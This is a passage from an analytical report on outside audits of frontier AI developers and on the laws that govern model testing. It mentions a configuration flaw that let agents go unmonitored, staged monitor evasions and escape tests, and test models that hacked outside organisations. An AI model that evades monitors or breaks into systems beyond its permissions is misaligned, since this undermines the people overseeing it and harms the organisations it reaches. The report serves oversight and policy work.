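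The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out terms that could apply to either approach. Under these terms, companies would host several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators could speak privately with staff and contact the board without going through management. Redactions would be time-limited and protect only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

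These proposals are mostly about models that already act as agents. To learn what a newly pretrained base model could become, evaluators would also need its training data and checkpoints, and permission to fine-tune it. The developer can provide this access before building any agent.

### What embedded assessments have found

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. According to Charnock and colleagues, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. In one case, changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, so it was much less likely to monitor that agent. METR thought this would be hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The problem was in the software surrounding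 the model, so testing the model through an interface would not have exposed it.

In July and August, METR and the research organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could ask how OpenAI had assembled the data and request more complete transcripts, but they could not query the model involved or directly inspect the infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Evaluators who work on site therefore still need access to the relevant systems.

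METR then carried out a larger assessment at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time workers. Over eleven weeks, that comes to about nine times as much work as the March pilot. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

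METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's version of the Epoch index gave an estimate of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate has doubled, Anthropic's models now improve as much in the six months after an audit as they previously did in a year.

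METR also had access to the private version of a risk report that Anthropic published in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

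This difference matters because a company may use such estimates to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed their early warning threshold.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

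Two weeks earlier, a lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence, but they may be able to publish less of it.

Terms for outside auditors have since improved in some respects. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had started to receive access like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), a French news report, notes that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions. The company can still require the team to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*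 (2026).

OpenAI has also agreed to host evaluators for longer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (November 16, 2026) describes plans for a team of six to work there for four months. The team will study whether training encourages models to undermine their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. It will also look for this behaviour in tests and internal use, and check whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research may publicly explain the limits on its work. The pilot is too new to have produced results.

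### A checklist for a base model

A checklist makes an audit easier to repeat, provided each item specifies what counts as a failure. The following example is for a developer that wants to build internal agents on a new base model and later publish its weights.

| Claim to check | Evidence to request | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The company tested the checkpoint it will use | Digital fingerprints of both sets of files | The files differ without an explanation |
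| The data contains no known leaked test questions | The raw data, filters and lists of removed documents | The auditor finds matches in the final data |
| The model lacks a particular dangerous ability | Token probabilities, several prompt formats and versions fine-tuned for the task | Any reliable method brings out the ability |
| Monitors cover all internal agents | Raw traffic records and permission to stage evasions | An agent works unmonitored |
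| Agents can't leave their isolated environment | Lists of permissions and permission to attempt escapes | An agent reaches a forbidden system |
| Staff act on alerts in time | Past alerts, interviews and an unannounced test alert | Nobody responds before the deadline |

If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen agent sessions and finds that the system monitored them all, up to 1% of all sessions could still be unmonitored, by the rule of three. At a million sessions a day, that could mean 10,000 unmonitored sessions daily. The auditor also needs to draw the sample from raw traffic, because the monitor's own records would omit any agent that the system had misclassified, which was the kind of fault METR found at Anthropic.

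Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. An auditor can easily confirm that a company has a monitor, but this is little evidence that the monitor works. They therefore want auditors to choose their own measures and change the audit's scope when they find something unexpected. A fixed checklist is a sensible minimum, but an auditor limited to one would have been unlikely to find the misclassified traffic.

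### Dependence on the company

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

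Evaluators have some ways to limit financial conflicts of interest. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, although it received free use of Anthropic's models. Apollo Research doesn't let people evaluate a company in which they have a financial interest. The AI Evaluator Forum wants to ban payments that depend on an evaluator's findings, protect evaluators from retaliatory lawsuits and secure their funding if they criticise a company. Brundage and colleagues also propose waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and standard contracts that stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor.

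These rules would do less about friendships, and they don't let an evaluator stop a release. Gyges is right that a voluntary arrangement can't replace a regulator. But an evaluator can be useful without the power to stop a release, as the vulnerabilities METR found in March show. METR also publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's risk assessment, which is some evidence that its ties to the company don't prevent criticism.

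### Too few auditors and no agreed standard

Few organisations can do this work, and staff who move into a developer's offices can't work on other tests. Six companies have until December 31 to hire outside auditors under a White House accord, and a team of six at each would require 36 specialists. Charnock and colleagues expect demand to attract more people and suggest shared methods and contract templates to reduce the work. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Setting these up would take time, and a shortage of auditors creates pressure to accredit people who aren't ready.

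Even excellent auditors need specific claims to check and agreed methods for checking them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies don't usually make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor could confirm or disprove. When a company reports good results on an alignment benchmark, outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught the model to do well on that benchmark. Cotra therefore thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature.

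Apollo Research's approach would partly address this by requiring developers to state claims that evaluators can test. The AEF-1 standard, whose early adopters include METR and SecureBio, sets minimum conditions for evaluations, such as sufficient access. Meeting the standard can make an evaluation more credible, but it doesn't establish what level of risk is acceptable. Cotra prefers publishing the evidence so that other researchers can examine it and develop better standards. Anthropic's redactions limited what they could examine, even though METR was open about the redactions.

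The lack of a standard matters less for some parts of an audit. An auditor doesn't need a theory of how models come to scheme to verify that a company tested the right checkpoint or that its monitor covers every agent. Until the science improves, auditors should report such facts separately from their judgments about overall risk.

### Security risks from access

Deep access also makes an evaluator a target for attackers, who could use stolen credentials to copy a model's weights, disable its safeguards or insert a backdoor. Charnock and colleagues take this warning from *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). METR (2026) reported two security incidents this year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried to get internal data through a connection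 it had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

Working on site can reduce these risks because evaluators use the company's equipment and don't need to send credentials over the internet. But they may overhear conversations or learn trade secrets unrelated to the audit. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervision, separate rooms, checks on what evaluators take away, and a waiting period before they can join a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they examined. An evaluator bound by such a rule could pose less risk than an employee free to join a rival immediately.

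The right precautions also depend on the developer's plans for the model. A developer that intends to keep the weights private has good reason to control white-box access tightly. If the developer will publish the weights within weeks, giving auditors white-box access early adds little risk of theft and may be the last chance to find a danger before an irreversible release.

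## What laws and government programmes require

Developers can refuse most outside audits, but a law can require them to accept one. Some laws apply to a model itself, usually once its training has used more than a set amount of computing power. Others apply to a particular use, such as screening job applicants, whichever model is used. The first three rows of the table list rules on models, and the rest list rules on uses and services.

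| Rule | Trigger | Test required | When it is due | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, systemic-risk models** | More than 10^25 training operations, or a Commission decision | Model evaluation, including simulated attacks | Throughout the model's life | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **California, SB 53** | More than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | The developer's own assessment of catastrophic risk | By release, with regular summaries on internal use | The public, and the state's emergency office for internal use | $1 million per violation |
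| **New York State, RAISE Act** | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | From January 1, 2027 | The public and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| **EU AI Act, high-risk uses** | Uses such as recruitment | Tests of accuracy and robustness, and checks of the data for bias | Before sale or use, from December 2, 2027 | National authorities, on request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
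| **New York City, Local Law 144** | A tool that substantially assists hiring or promotion decisions | Independent bias audit | Within the year before use | The public, in summary | $1,500 per violation |
| **China, generative AI measures** | A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment | Before launch | The internet regulator | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws |

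### European duties on the model

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, all providers of these models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers have stricter duties for models with *systemic risk*, meaning risk that comes from a model's most advanced abilities and could spread through the many products built on it.

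The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Pretraining the largest K2-Horizon model took about 2.1 × 10^24, roughly a fifth of that threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

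Article 55 of the Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. In its announcement of enforcement, the Commission lists dangers including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since August 10, 2026, sets out how a provider must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The AI Office may need their help, as Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff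 worked on AI safety.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU AI Act gives little detail about which tests to run or when. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) provides much of that detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

Signatories agree to run lighter tests at trigger points during a model's life. They can define these points by training compute, stage of development or who has access. A developer might run quick automated tests halfway through pretraining, at its end, and before staff start using the model. The developer must complete the full assessment before the model reaches the market. It then sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable.

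The full evaluations have to meet a higher standard. *Best Practice* (2026), by an international network of government testing bodies, notes that the Code requires internal validity (the test measures what it is supposed to measure), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (someone else can repeat it). Under the Code, testers should also match the elicitation that a realistic attacker could manage. The Code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had for Claude Mythos 5.1.

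A developer can do less if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been through the full assessment or have reached the market before the Code came out, and the developer must know enough about its architecture, abilities and safeguards. The new model must then meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause systemic harm.
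- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin.
- The developer knows of no difference in architecture, abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could raise the risk.

This is a sensible way to avoid repeating tests, but two of the conditions depend on what the developer knows. GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly below its predecessor on SecureBio's DNA-screening test, so it would have qualified on that benchmark alone. But it had almost stopped refusing requests, which OpenAI learned only because SecureBio tested for refusals. The benchmark condition also works poorly for base models, which often score low because they don't answer in the right format.

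### Companies that modify a model

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may become its legal provider. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification. If the company doesn't know how much compute the original model took to train, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model.

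Few companies will come near the one-third threshold. The fine-tuning data for the largest K2-Horizon model came to about 2% of its pretraining data, so an outsider would have to do roughly 15 times as much fine-tuning to reach it. The rule spares small firms from repeating a frontier developer's work, but it is a poor guide to danger because a small amount of training can remove refusals. The original developer therefore has to consider what others could turn its model into with little training.

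### The Commission's first inquiries

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over models that had hacked outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

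The Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings. On December 6, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources expected a formal investigation to begin in December or January.

A case would depend on whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Lawyers have argued that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents. The argument is strongest for the OpenAI research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

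The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of systemic-risk models as well as from their sale and use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. But Article 55 applies to models that fall under the Act, so it doesn't obviously cover a model that the Act's definition excludes.

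The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that a provider places a model on the market if it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. A developer that runs its staff's coding agents on an unreleased frontier model could therefore have the full duties, even though it might have none if it only experimented with the model.

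### Rules for particular uses

The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses apply to finished systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. The provider must manage the system's risks, check its data for bias, and test its accuracy and robustness against measures chosen in advance. For hiring tools, the provider can do the final conformity check itself.

These rules were due to start on August 2, 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*), that postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An employer in the EU can therefore use an interview-scoring tool without these tests until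 December 2027, though discrimination and privacy law already apply.

The developer of a base model usually has no high-risk duties, because a model alone isn't a system with a purpose. It is less clear whether a company that sells general access to a model has them. Draft guidance summarised in Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* would treat multi-purpose systems as high-risk unless their documentation, marketing and contracts all consistently exclude high-risk uses. A company couldn't avoid high-risk status by banning hiring uses in its terms if it also advertised to recruiters. A customer that ignores such a ban and turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

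New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool at least ten working days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

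The law sets no minimum ratio between groups' pass rates. An employer can use a tool that passes women half as often as men as long as it publishes that result, although it could still lose a discrimination case. The audit can also leave out many people. Eightfold's audit excluded the 43% of applicants whose gender the company didn't know.

Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

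### California and New York State

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, which thresholds they use and how they involve outsiders. The law doesn't prescribe any tests. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

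The developer has to publish a summary of its assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model. It also has to send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Unlike the European rules, these duties clearly cover an unreleased model that only staff use.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. The law is meant to produce evidence for later laws, so it lets companies design their own precautions and gives the government ways to check their claims.

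It also partly addresses the problem of companies rewriting their own rules. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days, and it can face a penalty for breaking the version in force. The developer can still loosen a threshold if it does so openly.

The law has two notable gaps. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below 10^26 operations, so the law wouldn't require the release report for them. And most kinds of incident that developers must report involve death or injury, so developers may not have to report a model that breaks into another company's servers. Singer and colleagues also think California needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

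New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to bring it close to SB 53, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no immediate danger to life. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to Singer and colleagues.

### The federal framework for hacking tests

No US federal law requires developers to test frontier models before release. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary process for testing models' hacking ability. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the White House had completed the framework by its deadline. As of September, the White House had reportedly not published the framework.

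Under the order, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), security agencies build a classified benchmark, and a model that reaches the secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before the developer offers the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Those partners can use the model early to strengthen their defences.

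There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. Published questions could end up in training data, and a published threshold would help attackers work out which models to look for. However, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can notice an error. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from AI developers, assess the models first and leave the final decision to the agencies. It also wants public criteria for trusted partners. Both changes would leave the test questions secret.

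The framework's narrow scope is a larger limitation. A model could do badly at hacking and still help someone make a biological weapon.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up one of its terms as "police yourselves".

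The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- **By December 31, 2026,** each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- **By January 31, 2027,** each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

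The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This requirement is a direct response to the summer's break-ins, and the quoted wording does not limit it to released models.

A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The accord sets no date for the auditor to finish and no penalty for missing any of the deadlines. The published commitments also don't specify whether anyone outside the company will read the findings or how much access the auditor gets, so an auditor given a few documents would count, as would one with an employee's access. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, which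 would be a chance to settle these points.

### Government testers

The US government's main civilian testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. The UK has the AI Security Institute. Both depend largely on developers' cooperation, and the UK institute has no legal power to demand access to a model.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which cites Politico. It concerned Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had all gone on sale on September 22. A senior US official said it was existing policy for American authorities to test every new frontier model first.

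The request concerned the order of testing and didn't rule out British tests. But pre-release time is short, so if the UK institute has to wait, it may get the model only after the public does, too late to have a fault fixed before release. The episode also shows that voluntary access is fragile, since a third party ended it even though neither the developers nor the testers had changed their minds.

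### Shared methods for testing

If governments tested in the same way, they could rely more on one another's results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes CAISI, the UK institute and their counterparts in eight other jurisdictions, including the EU, Japan and Kenya. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance, *Best Practice*, for outside evaluators who run existing tests that are marked automatically.

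Much of the guidance concerns elicitation. Evaluators should mark all models' answers the same way but may need to prompt each model differently, because a prompt that suits one model may reveal little about another. This matters particularly for base models, whose scores depend heavily on format. Evaluators should also record which settings they tried and discarded, whether safeguards were on, and which company hosted the model, since some hosts compress models or reduce the amount of text they can handle.

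The network calls it one of the most common and consequential mistakes to adjust prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. It suggests three separate sets:

- two to five questions to explore by hand
- 70–80% of the questions to tune prompts and settings
- 20–30% for the final score.

This avoids inflated scores but leaves fewer questions for calculating the final score. With a 500-question test, the final set might have only 100. If the model gets half of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, compared with about 4 for the full set. The network says that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more.

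The guidance leaves out the tests that matter most for dangerous abilities. It doesn't cover agents, safeguards, propensities, trials of how much a model helps people, or the interpretation of results. There is also no penalty for ignoring it. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will next focus particularly on agents.

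Members have published separate advice on some of the gaps. The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues for detailed reporting, though the AI Security Institute says it would withhold sensitive material such as weapons-related questions. France's institute recommends that evaluators with little money first work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision.

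### China's tests before launch

China's main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most general chatbots.

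GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in force since November 2025, sets unusually precise thresholds for the assessment. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. People must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand.

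Fixed pass marks make results easy to compare, and the limit on wrongful refusals stops a provider from passing with a chatbot that refuses nearly everything. But a model that gives 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 can pass, whether those answers are mildly offensive or seriously dangerous. Most of the 31 risks concern what a service says, such as political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights, so the standard is much less useful for testing whether an agent can break into a network. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (2025) discusses weapons and loss of control, but it isn't binding.

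These tests suit a finished service. A base model that hasn't learned to refuse requests would fail them, but it doesn't need to pass, because the Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

### A model that is trained but not released

Suppose an American company uses 3 × 10^25 operations to train a base model. For two months, the company only runs experiments on the model. Then it uses the model to build coding agents for its staff, some of whom are in Europe, and six months later it publishes the weights.

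| Stage | EU rules on models | California's SB 53 | White House accord, if the company signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiments** | Research exclusion probably applies | None for this model | Internal controls |
| **Staff agents** | Full duties probably apply | None for this model | Internal controls and audit |
| **Published weights** | Full duties | None for this model | Internal controls and audit |

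The model's training compute is three times the European threshold but less than a third of California's. If the company had used four times as much compute, California's SB 53 would cover the model from the start of training. Even then, the company would have to assess the model according to its own framework, and no law would require it to test the base model when pretraining ends.

A useful time to test the model is just before reinforcement learning, because that training gives the model practice at acting and may take place on a cluster that the model could try to escape from. OpenAI's guidelines call for a safety case at this point, and the Code of Practice lets a signatory choose it as a trigger, but both leave the decision to the company.

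A legal duty to test new base models need not be burdensome. The developer could record the checkpoint, run light fine-tuning and a short set of tests for dangerous abilities, and keep the results for a regulator or auditor. It would do most of this work before release anyway. The main difficulty is defining when pretraining ends, because developers disagree about whether it includes mid-training. A law could avoid this problem by requiring the tests before the developer first gives a model tools or lets it act over many steps.

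### Binding and voluntary testing

The case for binding rules is that developers can decline voluntary tests when testing matters most, since a company that expects a bad result or is racing a competitor has the strongest reason to refuse. Binding rules also stop a careful company from losing business to one that skips the tests, and they let regulators obtain more information. OpenAI and Anthropic had cooperated with the AI Office before October, but the office had to make a formal request for what their voluntary documents had left out. In Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience calls current safeguards "entirely inadequate" and says that even staff at AI companies feel powerless to control the pace.

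Supporters of voluntary testing reply that the science changes too fast for legislation. A 2024 law that specified a set of multiple-choice tests would now require tests that the best models have nearly mastered. Laws also take a long time. Europe delayed its high-risk rules by 16 months just before they were due to start, while the White House accord went from signature to dated commitments in about nine weeks. Developers may also be more open with a tester who can't fine them, and they can share models with security agencies without a public process that might help attackers.

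The speed of the accord is not very impressive, because the companies agreed mostly to hire people and write standards. The argument about science is stronger, but it applies only to the choice of tests. It does not justify letting a developer refuse access, hide an incident or ignore its own published thresholds. SB 53 and the Code of Practice already separate these questions to some extent by making assessment and reporting legal duties while allowing the methods to change without new legislation.

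Binding rules can also be too weak to make much difference. Local Law 144's fines are small, and the city has rarely found a violation. A $1 million penalty under SB 53 is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, whereas a Commission fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic may show whether it is willing to impose such a fine over a model that was still in testing.
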